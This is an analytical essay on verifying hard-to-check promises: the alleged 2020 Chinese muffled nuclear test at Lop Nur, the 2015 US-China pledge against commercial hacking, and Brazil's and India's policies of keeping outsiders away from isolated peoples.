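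Both statements can be true, since the CTBTO could have recorded the two events and found nothing in them that pointed to a test. But anyone who read only the first statement would naturally assume that the instruments had recorded nothing of interest. Li Song, China's ambassador in Vienna, relied on that statement when he denied the accusation on 11 February. He says it "fully demonstrates" that the charge is groundless (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). It doesn't, because the United States was alleging a test muffled to well below the limit, and the CTBTO would probably have found no identifiable test even if that test had taken place. According to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira in *Nuclear Testing*, China has kept to its denial without commenting on the two events.

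### What outsiders could establish

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, examined the signal independently. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so it produces mostly compressional waves, in which the rock moves back and forth along the wave's path. An earthquake is a slip along a fault and usually produces stronger shear waves, in which the rock moves from side to side. NORSAR found that the compressional waves at 09:18 were strong compared with the shear waves, which fits an explosion. But earthquakes radiate unevenly, and a single station may lie in a direction where the shear waves are weak. NORSAR warned that small earthquakes can look like explosions when only one good station has recorded them. It also couldn't locate the source precisely. Liang reports that NORSAR concluded it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

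Seismologists can do much better with a stronger signal. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared recordings of a magnitude 4.8 event near Lop Nur, taken from across central Asia, with those of older earthquakes and nuclear tests, and found that the event looked more like the earthquakes. Magnitude scales are logarithmic, so the waves from a magnitude 2.75 event would be about a hundred times smaller.

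Rodgers and Bermudez, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compared satellite images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. That is some evidence against heavy digging there in those three months, but much weaker evidence against a small blast in a cavity that China had dug earlier, or in another part of the very large site. Rodgers and Bermudez themselves call the images inconclusive. They also found no seismic event at the site in public databases, and cited Floyd's first statement in support.

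### The arithmetic of muffling

An explosion packed tightly into rock crushes and cracks the rock around it, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the hot gas spreads out first, and its pressure on the walls is low enough for the rock to flex and spring back. An explosion of this kind is "fully decoupled", in the terms of the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), though some waves still escape, and enlarging the cavity further does not muffle them any more. The strength of the muffling is the decoupling factor, D:

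apparent yield = true yield / D

The highest factor on record is 70, from a test in a salt dome. The National Academies study gives a factor of 20 to 40 for hard rock.

| True yield | Apparent yield in hard rock, D = 20 | Apparent yield in hard rock, D = 40 | Apparent yield in salt, D = 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kilotons | 500 tonnes | 250 tonnes | about 140 tonnes |
| 1 kiloton | 50 tonnes | 25 tonnes | about 14 tonnes |
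| 400 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 10 tonnes | about 6 tonnes |
| 200 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 5 tonnes | about 3 tonnes |

On paper, then, a state could test a weapon about two-thirds as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb without exceeding the network's published limit.

*US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, from New Paradigms Forum, gives the American estimate of the June 2020 yield as 10 tons if the explosion was packed into hard rock. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) gives NORSAR's estimate as 3 to 15 tonnes. A decoupling factor of 20 to 40 would raise NORSAR's range to between 60 and 600 tonnes. Yeaw said that the yield could not be determined without knowing the decoupling factor.

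*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, derives a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes from the American figure. It treats a yield that large as a strong sign of a nuclear explosion, since permitted experiments are much smaller. This is circular, because the estimate already assumes a muffled explosion. Without that assumption, a few tonnes of ordinary explosive could have produced the signal, as the nuclear analyst Christopher Wright says in Stone's *Alleged Chinese nuclear blast may reignite testing* (2026).

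SWP also suggests that the second tremor was the cavity collapsing 12 seconds after the blast, as sometimes happens after underground explosions. However, the CTBTO's published coordinates for the two events are nearly 60 km apart, so this explanation works only if at least one location is badly wrong, which is possible for signals this weak. A collapse would also suggest that the blast had damaged the cavity walls, which should not happen in a fully decoupled test.

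### Why hiding a test is hard

The first obstacle is the size of the cavity. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) gives a radius of about 20 metres for a one-kiloton test, while the National Research Council's calculation for salt at a depth of one kilometre uses about 25 metres. The volume grows in proportion to the yield, so a 10-kiloton test would need a radius of roughly 43 to 54 metres, making the cavity about as wide as a football pitch is long. In granite, even a 43-metre radius would mean digging out almost 900,000 tonnes of rock and hiding it from satellites. The 20-metre figure may also be too small for granite, where engineers have little experience. They can dissolve a cavity in salt with water, but they must then pump out the brine, and the empty cavity is stable only within a limited range of depths.

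These difficulties make a hidden 10-kiloton test look implausible, but they are much weaker evidence against the test the United States alleges. For a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes, a cavity 12 to 15 metres in radius might be enough.

Escaping gas can also reveal a test. Kitov notes that vaporised material may seep to the surface through cracks in hard rock, so radionuclide sensors could detect a test that seismometers had missed. Thick salt would contain the gas much better and muffle the blast more. Rodgers and Bermudez think Lop Nur suits decoupling because it is built into a salt lake, but Liang points out that China's past tests there were in granite or other rock. Salt on a lake bed doesn't establish that there is a thick layer of it at the right depth. Osugi notes that nobody has announced finding radioactive material from June 2020. This would be stronger evidence that China held no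 test if anyone had said how thoroughly they looked.

The tester also can't be sure how well the muffling will work. Kitov cites experiments with chemical explosives in long, tunnel-like cavities that reduced the signal by a factor of only about 5 to 10. If engineers planned on a factor of 40 for a 10-kiloton test and got 10, the network would record the equivalent of 1,000 tonnes, twice its detection limit. The explosion may also be larger than planned. Rodgers and Bermudez mention an American safety test in 1957 that unexpectedly yielded 500 tons. A cautious cheat would therefore test at a much smaller yield than the table allows.

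The verifier has the same uncertainty about its chance of detecting such a test, and experiments can reduce that uncertainty. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives and used radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of decoupled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

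### Thirty candidates and one entry

The CTBTO's analysts publish a reviewed bulletin of seismic events. Kitov re-examined the CTBTO network's recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020 to look for events the analysts might have missed in an area of roughly 750 by 780 km that includes Lop Nur.

The standard software compares the signal's average strength over a short window with its average over a longer one, and flags a sudden rise. It doesn't use the signal's shape. Kitov used waveform cross-correlation, which slides the recording of a known event, called a template, along the new data to find similar shapes. This method can detect much weaker signals if they come from near the template event. Kitov used 76 past events from the area as templates and combined matches at several stations into candidate events.

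The search produced 30 candidates. The bulletin listed only one event, which matched one of the 30. That event had a magnitude of 3.87 and occurred at 10:38 UTC on 22 June, 80 minutes after the alleged test. It is probably the earthquake that Rodgers and Bermudez found in American records and placed about 200 km from the test site.

The 30 candidates are automatic detections that analysts haven't reviewed, not suspected nuclear tests, and some may be false alarms. Twenty fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining and other industrial activity. Kitov had only the date of the alleged test, from news reports, and doesn't say whether any candidate matches the 09:18 signal. The templates came from a bulletin covering 2003 onwards, after China's last declared test in 1996, so they were probably recordings of earthquakes and industrial blasts, and a muffled nuclear explosion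 in a new place might not resemble any of them.

Even so, an event's absence from the bulletin is poor evidence that nothing happened. Small earthquakes outnumber large ones in a fairly regular pattern, and Kitov found that the bulletin for the wider region lists fewer events below about magnitude 4 than that pattern predicts. An event of magnitude 2.75 is well within the range where entries are missing. For example, the two tremors the CTBTO described in its statement on 17 February were inside Kitov's search area, yet neither was in the bulletin.

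Kitov's count of ten candidates a day over the whole area means that the chance of one in any particular minute is below 1%, and the chance of one near Lop Nur is smaller still. If the United States had a separate reason to suspect a test at 09:18, such as an intercepted message, a tremor there at that minute would strongly support that suspicion. If its analysts began with the seismic records and picked out a suspicious signal, the timing adds nothing. American officials haven't said which happened. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether there was other intelligence, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

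### Why nobody can go and look

The treaty provides ways to follow up a signal that the network can't explain. A state could ask China for clarification, either directly or through the CTBTO, and could then request an on-site inspection. As Stone describes, inspectors could measure gravity and electrical resistance at the surface to look for hidden cavities, and use seismometers to map what lies beneath. They could also sample for radioactive gas.

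None of this is available until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, Russia remains a signatory but withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan haven't signed. Both states in this dispute are therefore among those preventing inspections, and the United States said in 2025 that it was not pursuing ratification.

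An inspection might not have settled the matter anyway. The treaty limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres, with no two points more than 50 km apart, so a single area couldn't include both of the CTBTO's published locations. Some evidence has also disappeared since 2020 because radioactive xenon decays within weeks, although a large cavity could still be there.

China's earthquake agency runs a dense network of seismometers that is largely closed to outsiders, and the geophysicist Paul Richards told Stone that its records could settle the dispute over the June 2020 event. According to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, an American report in 2020 complained that China was blocking the CTBTO's access to seismic sensors. China's failure to release the records is only weak evidence against it, because China is secretive about its nuclear weapons in general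 and might well withhold the records either way.

The United States has its own reasons to accuse China of testing. In October 2025 President Trump ordered a return to nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and in August 2026 Yeaw was still citing suspected Chinese tests to justify preparing to test (Salem 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*). Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that the nuclear powers could visit one another's test sites without waiting for the treaty to take effect. According to SWP, the Biden administration had already invited Chinese and Russian observers to Nevada, but both countries declined.

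## The 2015 pledge between the United States and China on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not carry out or "knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking, if the aim was to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. The pledge, as set out in the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), also covers trade secrets and other confidential business information. In remarks transcribed by the White House (2015), Obama shortened the condition about intent to "for commercial advantage".

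American officials had alleged for years that Chinese hackers, many of them soldiers, were stealing business secrets worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Obama did not ask China to give up all spying, and the pledge exempts a wide range of espionage that the United States wanted its own agencies to continue (The Diplomat, 2018). Chinese hackers had recently taken 22 million records from the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps files on American government employees, and the pledge would not have forbidden this. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), no Chinese leader had previously recognised the American distinction between hacking for commercial purposes and for national security. The G20 group of large economies accepted the same rule against commercial hacking in November 2015.

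### Proving the purpose

To show a breach of the 2015 pledge, a verifier has to prove that someone stole business information, that a government did it or knowingly supported it, and that the purpose was commercial. A nuclear explosion, by contrast, breaks the test ban whatever its purpose.

The purpose of a theft is the hardest part to prove. A hacker who copies the design of a navigation system leaves the same traces whether the design is for an air force or a maker of civilian equipment. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security firm FireEye, uses navigational technology as its example of data that could serve military, security and economic ends equally well. FireEye's analysts could not classify such a theft without knowing who used the data afterwards, and that evidence is in China. CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) describes the result as a grey zone around non-compliance.

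Investigators sometimes find evidence of purpose. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five officers of the Chinese army's Unit 61398 with hacking companies. They alleged that a state-owned Chinese company had hired the unit to build a secret database of corporate intelligence, which would be a fairly clear commercial purpose. The indictment was much vaguer about who received files stolen from the solar-panel maker SolarWorld. It implied that they had gone to one or more Chinese exporters of solar products, but the China specialist Greg Austin pointed out in MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) that about 400 firms fit that description.

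The word "knowingly" leaves another gap. Chinese hackers include soldiers, contractors, criminals and self-described patriots, and outsiders often can't tell who directs them. If an officer sells stolen designs on the side and the leadership doesn't know, the government has not broken its promise, which gives the leadership a reason not to find out.

The two governments also did not agree on a way to check compliance. They set up a ministerial dialogue that would meet twice a year, but its job was to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with cybercrime. Two months after the announcement, Mussington (2015), in *The Missing Compliance Framework in the 2015 U.S.-China Cybersecurity Agreement*, criticised the agreement for lacking a verification mechanism and clear definitions. It was unclear, for example, whether the pledge protected operating data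 from a power grid or similar system. Mussington wanted a framework that could detect changes in hackers' behaviour after the agreement, and changes in their attack platforms that suggested they were preparing hidden infrastructure. He also thought private security companies might be able to document the level of hacking before the pledge, as a baseline.

### Security firms as verifiers

Private companies became the main public verifiers because businesses already paid them to monitor networks and investigate break-ins, which gave them access to the evidence. FireEye, for example, combined records from its subsidiary Mandiant's investigations, the client networks it monitored, and its security products. Porter (2017), FireEye's chief intelligence strategist, wrote in *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control* that its customers included more than half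 of the Fortune 500.

Attribution, or establishing who was behind an intrusion, starts with grouping related break-ins. If two break-ins use the same unusual malware, controlled from the same servers, the same people probably carried out both. Hackers reuse tools, servers and staff, so the links between victims accumulate. Analysts then look for signs of where the group works, such as language settings in the malware, the hours when the hackers are active, and file paths from a programmer's computer. Finally, they ask who would want everything the group has taken. In Porter's example, if a group targets legislatures in Southeast Asia, Chinese dissidents in California and sensitive information controlled by the American government, it would be hard to name a likely sponsor other than Beijing.

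FireEye's analysts acknowledge that they never get a "smoking gun" and that hackers can plant false clues, though they expect human error to expose most attempts to do so. In 2013, carelessness helped Mandiant publicly link Unit 61398 to years of corporate theft, because some of the unit's hackers had used the army's hacking infrastructure to log in to their own Facebook and Twitter accounts. The method works best against groups that make such mistakes. If a group used new tools and servers for every victim, analysts might never recognize that the attacks came from the same group.

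### What FireEye counted

In June 2016, nine months after the pledge, FireEye published its study of 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It identified 262 compromises between early 2013 and mid-2016, defining a compromise as a successful remote entry into a victim's network. Of these, 182 were in the networks of American organisations and 80 were in 25 other countries.

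According to Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, the number of active compromises fell from 60 in February 2013 to under 10 in May 2016. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that it rose above 70 in between. The fall is more credible because FireEye, which reported it, sells protection against hackers and so had a commercial reason to find more hacking. In August 2016, when its executives announced that they would lay off about 10% of the staff, they blamed the downturn in Chinese activity.

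The chart counts compromises active in each month, so it counts a year-long intrusion twelve times. The line could therefore fall because hackers broke in less often or because victims removed them sooner. The counts for the last few months are also probably too low, because companies often discover an intrusion long after it began. That delay cannot explain a fall that started two years before publication, but it makes the very low figures for spring 2016 less reliable.

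Thirteen of the groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. FireEye described ten sets of intrusions from about this period. In one, three groups entered the networks of four companies involved in making semiconductors or the chemicals for them. In another, hackers at an American technology company compressed files on navigational software, probably to steal them. Others installed back doors at an American healthcare organisation and an aerospace company to let them return later. The hackers stole login credentials in several cases, but FireEye did not report a completed theft of technology in any of the ten.

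So none of the ten is a clear breach, though several look like preparation for one. FireEye told Reuters that at least two American firms had been victims in 2016, both of which had government contracts (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, 2016). The hackers could have been looking for military information, which the pledge allowed them to take.

### Fewer intrusions or better hiding

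The number of intrusions a firm detects is roughly the number that take place multiplied by the detection probability, d. FireEye's monthly count fell to about a sixth of its early-2013 level. A sixfold drop in hacking would produce that result, but so would a fall in d from 60% to 10% with no change in hacking, or half as many intrusions with d at a third of its old value. FireEye's report gives no estimate of d, whereas the test-ban network has a published detection limit of 500 tonnes. Here d also depends on whether the hackers target FireEye's customers.

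The timing counts against the pledge as the cause of the fall. The decline began in mid-2014, and the count was down to about ten a month by the start of September 2015, so roughly nine-tenths of the drop from the peak came before the two presidents met. FireEye's analysts noticed a further dip just before Xi's visit and suggested that someone may have ordered it to avoid embarrassment, but the count was already falling.

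Several earlier causes are plausible. Mandiant exposed Unit 61398 in 2013, the Justice Department indicted its officers in 2014, and the Obama administration threatened sanctions in 2015. Xi was also reorganising the army, bringing its hackers under central control and punishing officers who used state resources for private gain. James Lewis of CSIS told MIT Technology Review that China was complying with the agreement because it wanted to modernise the army and reduce corruption. In *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts*, Goldsmith (2016) thinks American exposure of the hacking helped by showing Xi what his own hackers were doing.

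These causes don't count against compliance, because a government keeps a promise not to steal if it doesn't steal, whatever its reason. Xi may have been willing to sign because his policy had already changed. The causes matter more for predicting whether the fall in hacking will last. If hacking fell because an army reorganisation had disrupted the units, which a FireEye manager called a possible "administrative lull", it could rise again once the new units were ready. A fall caused by a settled decision to stop would probably last longer.

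Greater stealth is harder to rule out. Michael Chertoff, a former homeland security secretary, imagined Beijing's instruction as "Guys, cool the hot-rodding," meaning that hackers should steal what is worth stealing, but less obviously. Porter concedes that FireEye could have missed intrusions, and that hackers could have moved to companies without outside security firms or to the foreign subsidiaries and partners of American companies. But he considers it almost certain that some firm or victim would have noticed if hacking had continued on the old scale.

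The hackers' behaviour elsewhere is some evidence for his view. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* reports that Kaspersky, a Russian security company with a different set of customers, also saw a dramatic drop in the theft of American and British intellectual property by Chinese-speaking groups after the pledge. At the same time, Kaspersky saw Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly triple in the first seven months of 2016. A group called Mirage, or APT 15, seems to have stopped attacking American energy companies and turned to Russian and other governments. If Kaspersky could still recognise the group in Russia, the group more likely withdrew from American networks than got better at hiding there, unless it saved its best tools for the United States.

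FireEye also found no coordinated change in methods. One group used the same tools and servers against chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016. Another replaced many of its tools after a report exposed one of them, so some of the decline may be due to groups hiding better. Because the study covered only groups that FireEye already suspected, a new unit with new tools would not have appeared in the chart.

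Security firms could measure d by hiring people to stage break-ins with the newest known techniques and recording how many the defenders caught each year. They could also compare what two firms find in the same networks. If one firm finds 20 intrusions, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The firms found 25 between them, so about five escaped both. This works only if the two firms' chances of finding an intrusion are independent. Very stealthy intrusions would escape both, and the estimate would be too low.

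Old break-ins discovered later are stronger evidence. If investigators in 2018 keep finding intrusions that began in 2015 or 2016, the original counts were too low. Some were found. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two men with hacking in association with China's Ministry of State Security. They alleged that since about 2014 the hackers had broken into companies that manage other firms' computers and used that access to reach the clients. Clients have trouble noticing such an intrusion because it comes through a supplier they trust. The case supports the view that some of the hacking had become harder to detect, though it doesn't show that the total had stayed the same.

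### The official verdicts

Unlike security firms, American intelligence agencies could intercept messages and recruit informants. In 2016 the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA said that hacking from China had declined. But an unnamed official told Reuters that the government wasn't ready to declare China fully compliant.

By 2018 Americans disagreed about whether China was keeping the pledge. The US Trade Representative concluded that China carried out and supported intrusions into American companies' networks to get trade secrets and commercial information. The office was building a legal case for tariffs on Chinese goods, which gave it a reason to look for violations. In July the State Department cited this finding but said only that it was "closely monitoring" China's adherence, according to Inside Cybersecurity. That month Lewis said that "most people think it's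 holding", as Mitchell reported in *CSIS' Lewis* (2018).

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute then examined China's pledge to the United States and similar ones to Australia and Germany, and found that China had clearly or probably broken all three. Segal's *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?* reports that much of the hacking had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers chose targets more carefully and hid better. The institute relied on public reports and on interviews with officials and security companies, so its finding is only partly independent of theirs. Segal thinks verifiers should measure the harm to American economic interests, since a few well-chosen thefts can matter more than many indiscriminate ones.

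In November 2018 a reporter asked Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, whether China was violating the agreement. "We think they are," he said, and added that China was "well beyond the bounds" of it, although the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically". The pledge allowed no theft, so China could still be violating it after such a drop. China's foreign ministry said the accusation lacked a factual basis, according to Reuters' *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*. Outsiders could not easily judge who was right, because evidence about the purpose of the attacks would probably have come from intelligence sources that the United States would not want to reveal.

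The argument has since shifted to whether spying on companies is wrong. In 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that Chinese firms in artificial intelligence, semiconductors and biotechnology were legitimate targets. China's commerce ministry called this "bandit logic" and accused the United States of double standards, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026) goes further than Ellis and questions the longstanding US policy against spying to help American businesses. The essay cites a CSIS count of 224 Chinese-sponsored espionage incidents against the United States from 2000 to 2023, more than half of them aimed at commercial technologies. That count can't show whether China kept its promise, because it includes fifteen years before the pledge and sorts incidents by target rather than purpose.

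Ellis's position need not contradict the pledge, which allows a government to steal a chip company's designs to learn about a rival's weapons. But China can make the same argument about American chip companies. As both governments treat more commercial technology as a national security matter, each can justify more theft as permitted espionage, and a verifier will find it harder to prove that a given theft broke the promise.

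## Peoples living in isolation and the promise not to enter

Brazil and India have each promised to stay out of places where people live who want no contact with the outside world. This promise is easier to define than the one on commercial hacking, because anyone who crosses the boundary breaks it, whatever their purpose. But the people it protects can't check whether it is being kept. They almost certainly don't know the promise exists, and if a stranger lands on their beach, they can't report it or find out who sent him.

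Isolated peoples usually know that others live around them. FUNAI, Brazil's agency for Indigenous peoples, calls groups isolated if they have no permanent relationship with the wider society or deal with it only rarely. The anthropologist Glenn Shepard, quoted in Oliveira (2026), *Brasil tem 115 registros de povos indígenas isolados*, says that some groups fled during the rubber boom of about 1895 to 1912, when rubber barons enslaved and killed Amazonian peoples, and have avoided everyone else since.

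### Who has to stay out

Until 1987 Brazilian officials believed they could protect isolated peoples only by contacting them. In June of that year FUNAI's contact specialists met to review the results. According to the online encyclopedia *Indigenous Peoples in Brazil*, they decided to contact isolated groups only if those groups were at risk, and no longer just to clear land for infrastructure. They also recognised that forced contact had been a mistake and that the lack of health care afterwards had tragic consequences, according to Oviedo, Batista and Santos (2021), in *Violence and human rights*. The policy now leaves it to the isolated group to start any contact.

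The policy applies to FUNAI's own staff as well as outsiders. FUNAI can decide who enters or crosses land where isolated groups live, and it can restrict the use of land that the state has not yet demarcated as Indigenous territory. FUNAI has 12 field teams for this work, according to Gonçalves (2025), in *Brazil has highest number of isolated tribes, but protection is patchy*. The teams control access from guarded posts, with police help in some places. One territory, the Javari Valley, is about the size of Austria.

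India's best-known case, North Sentinel in the Andaman archipelago, is much smaller. The island is roughly the size of Manhattan, and the reserve around it extends five kilometres out to sea. The coast guard and marine police patrol it. The *Andaman and Nicobar Islands (Protection of Aboriginal Tribes) Regulation* (1956), available in India Code, allows officials to arrest suspects without a warrant. Since 2012 a person who encroaches on a reserve, hunts there or photographs its people can get up to three years in prison, and one who introduces alcohol or explosives can get seven (Ministry of Tribal Affairs, *Buffer Zone*, 2012). Travel agents also commit an offence if they advertise tours to see the tribes, according to an official notice in Andaman Sheekha.

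### Finding people without meeting them

A guardian has to know roughly where a group lives before it can keep others away. In Brazil the first sign is often a report from neighbours. The Xikrin, for example, told an anthropologist about people living to the north of their land who resembled a group they had met in 1987 (Indigenous Peoples in Brazil's *Where are the isolated groups?*). FUNAI's staff collect such reports, compare them with maps and send an expedition to look for huts, gardens, tools and footprints. In July 2024 a team in the Kawahiva do Rio Pardo territory found handmade tools, honey-gathering sites and footprints, including children's (Brazil Reports' *Protecting the uncontacted*). Children's footprints are especially useful for distinguishing an isolated group from illegal loggers, who seldom bring their families.

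Aircraft and drones can photograph roofs and gardens. FUNAI has also used automatic cameras in the Massaco territory. In December 2024, newspapers published the cameras' pictures of a group of men, which gave outsiders a first clear look at a people the agency had protected from a distance for decades.

FUNAI lists 115 records of isolated groups, of which it has confirmed 29 and is still studying 86. In March 2025 it listed 114, of which it had confirmed 28 (Agência Brasil, 2025). The number of records may differ from the number of peoples, because a nomadic group might leave traces in two places and produce two records, and an old record might refer to a group that has since died out. There may also be groups that nobody has reported. The campaign group Survival International counts 196 isolated peoples in ten countries, a figure that CTI (2025), a Brazilian organisation that works with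 Indigenous peoples, also cites.

The same methods are worse at showing that nobody else has gone in. Satellite images reveal new roads, clearings and airstrips, so they have a fair chance of detecting loggers or ranchers. They won't show a lone missionary walking under the trees, and rain may wash away the missionary's footprints long before the next expedition.

### Two landings on North Sentinel

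In November 2018 John Allen Chau, a 26-year-old American missionary, paid fishermen to take him to North Sentinel. He got past the coast guard and marine police (Arab News, *Encroaching world threatens India’s last ‘uncontacted’ tribe*) and went ashore, where islanders killed him. The fishermen later told the police what they had seen (Hauser and Kumar (2025), *YouTuber is arrested after leaving Diet Coke on isolated tribe’s island*), and Chau had left the fishermen a diary. The police had a good account of the breach, but they could not investigate the scene. They watched the beach from a boat, withdrew when armed islanders appeared, and never recovered the body.

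The second landing was on 29 March 2025, when Mykhailo Polyakov, a 24-year-old American YouTuber, crossed about 35 km of open sea in a motorised inflatable boat. He blew a whistle offshore for about an hour, but nobody appeared. He then spent about five minutes on the beach, where he left a can of Diet Coke and a coconut, collected sand and recorded a video (CTV News' *US tourist arrested for landing on forbidden Indian tribal island*). A fisherman spotted him on his way back, according to International Business Times UK, and the police arrested him two days later. His own footage proved that he had landed. He had already tried to reach the island in October 2024, when hotel staff stopped him, and in January 2025.

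A court granted Polyakov bail on 27 April, after less than a month in custody, but he had to stay in the Andaman and Nicobar Islands until the case ended, according to the reporter Vikramaditya. He went home a year later, after serving his sentence and paying a fine of 15,000 rupees, about £127 (The Wave Andaman's *US YouTuber leaves Andaman after serving sentence*). He published his video of the trip in May 2026.

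In both cases the patrols failed to stop the landing, and the police relied on fishermen to find out about it. Both men also kept records of what they did, and Polyakov wanted an audience. A poacher who lands for water or turtle eggs wants nobody to know, and a fisherman who sees him may keep quiet if he is fishing illegally himself. Mongabay's *India’s isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar* (2026) lists illegal fishing among the threats to the archipelago's peoples. The two known landings are therefore not a reliable measure of how many there have been.

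### Recorded sermons in the Javari Valley

An outsider can also try to influence a protected people without visiting them. On 27 July 2025, The Guardian and the Brazilian newspaper O Globo reported that solar-powered devices playing Bible passages and religious talks had turned up among the Korubo in the Javari Valley. The device is about the size of a mobile phone and can play indefinitely on solar power. Local people reported up to seven of them, but the reporters obtained photographs and video of only one, in the possession of Mayá, the community's matriarch (The Guardian's *Missionaries Using Secret Audio Devices To Evangelise Brazil’s Isolated Peoples* (2025)).

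Despite that headline, the Korubo in the village are a recently contacted people, not an isolated one, but the government still forbids attempts to convert them in their territory. A military police sergeant at the valley's entrance post heard about the devices from an Indigenous person stationed there. The owners didn't want to give them up, so the sergeant sent photographs to police intelligence. He had heard nothing back when the reporters spoke to him.

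The device was a Messenger. In Touch Ministries, a Baptist organisation in Atlanta, gives these devices away in more than 100 languages. Its chief operating officer, Seth Grey, said he had personally delivered 48 to the Wai Wai, another people in the Brazilian Amazon, about four years earlier. But he said none should be in the Javari Valley and that his staff "don't go anywhere we're not allowed". He added that he knew of missionaries from other organisations who took the devices to places that prohibit them.

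His denial is compatible with the evidence. The device can be traced to its maker and still holds the whole message. Most persuasion leaves less evidence than that, but it doesn't show who carried the device up the river. A missionary may have left it there, or people may have passed it from village to village because it was useful as a torch. Before the pandemic, people had accused three missionaries of planning to contact the Korubo, and during the pandemic a court barred the three from the territory. That makes it more plausible that a missionary left the device, but nothing published connects those three to the devices. No one seems to have established whether the recordings, which were in Portuguese and Spanish, changed what any Korubo believed.

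The case became known because the Korubo already had neighbours and officials they could talk to. If somebody left the same device beside a path used by an isolated group, FUNAI would probably learn of it only if an expedition happened to find it. Daniel Luís Dalberto, an agent at the federal prosecutor's office who monitors these peoples' rights, told The Guardian that such methods are "almost impossible to combat".

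### When checking breaks the promise

FUNAI could look for such devices by sending more expeditions, but each one takes outsiders into the territory, where they may bring germs or meet someone by accident. Suppose there is a 10% chance that loggers are inside a territory, and an expedition has a 50% chance of finding them if they are. One expedition in 20 will then find loggers. If one expedition in 100 causes an outbreak of disease, FUNAI will cause one outbreak for every five invasions it discovers. That might be worth it if FUNAI can remove the loggers quickly, but if it can't, the expeditions put the people at risk for very little benefit.

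Watching from a distance reduces the danger of infection but can break a separate promise not to watch. In 2017 a FUNAI drone filmed people walking through a clearing in the Javari Valley. AFP's *Isolated tribe members in Brazil spotted in drone footage* (2018) notes that they had little idea anyone was watching. The Sentinelese have driven off aircraft that came too close, so even a flight can disturb the people it is meant to protect. In Massaco, FUNAI leaves metal tools to discourage the people there from looking for tools on farms and in logging camps, and it placed its cameras near a spot where it leaves them. The gifts may well prevent dangerous meetings, but they also change how the people live, and the cameras record people whom FUNAI itself has attracted.

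Indian anthropologists call their approach "hands-off, eyes-on". M. Sasikumar, who defends it in an interview with The Hindu, has taken part in an aerial survey of the island. Counting from a distance gives poor results. In 2011 Indian census workers counted 15 Sentinelese from offshore, while other estimates run from about 50 to 200. The central government still faces the problem of how to count them in the next census, according to the Tamil-language newspaper Daily Thanthi (2026). The numbers are so uncertain that an epidemic could kill a third of the islanders without outsiders being able to tell.

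Guardians can avoid some of this by watching the people who have to stay out. The verifier can learn about intruders from a post at a river mouth, a radar covering the sea around an island or a check on who is buying inflatable boats, while learning almost nothing about the population. These methods won't catch an intruder who is already inside or a guardian who breaks its own rules.

### The guardian's interests

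When FUNAI confirms that a group exists, the state has to protect land that ranchers, loggers or miners may want, so a government has a reason not to look very hard. Fábio Ribeiro, a former FUNAI official who coordinates an observatory of isolated peoples, told Gonçalves that FUNAI needs a photograph taken alongside the people to protect their land, while a statement that no isolated people live there is enough to open it for development. He exaggerates the need for a photograph, since FUNAI confirms groups from footprints and tools, but he is right that such a statement is much too weak a basis for opening the land, because it is only as reliable as the search behind it.

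FUNAI blames its backlog of 86 unconfirmed records on limited resources and a shortage of people who can read traces in the forest. That is plausible, but it can't explain every case. In September 2021 a FUNAI team confirmed a new group in Lábrea, in southern Amazonas state. The news got out, but when Brasil de Fato reported on the finding the following year, the agency's leadership under President Jair Bolsonaro's government had still not officially recognised it.

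Recognition doesn't bring quick protection. Workers finished marking the boundaries of the Kawahiva territory in 2026, more than 27 years after FUNAI confirmed that isolated people lived there, and the president still had to sign the final order (Survival, *Vitória*, 2026). At Itapiranga, in Amazonas, neighbours have seen isolated people in the forest, but in September 2026 church organisations were still asking for an order restricting use of the land (Apel, *Cimi e CPT lançam documentário “Isolados”*, 2026).

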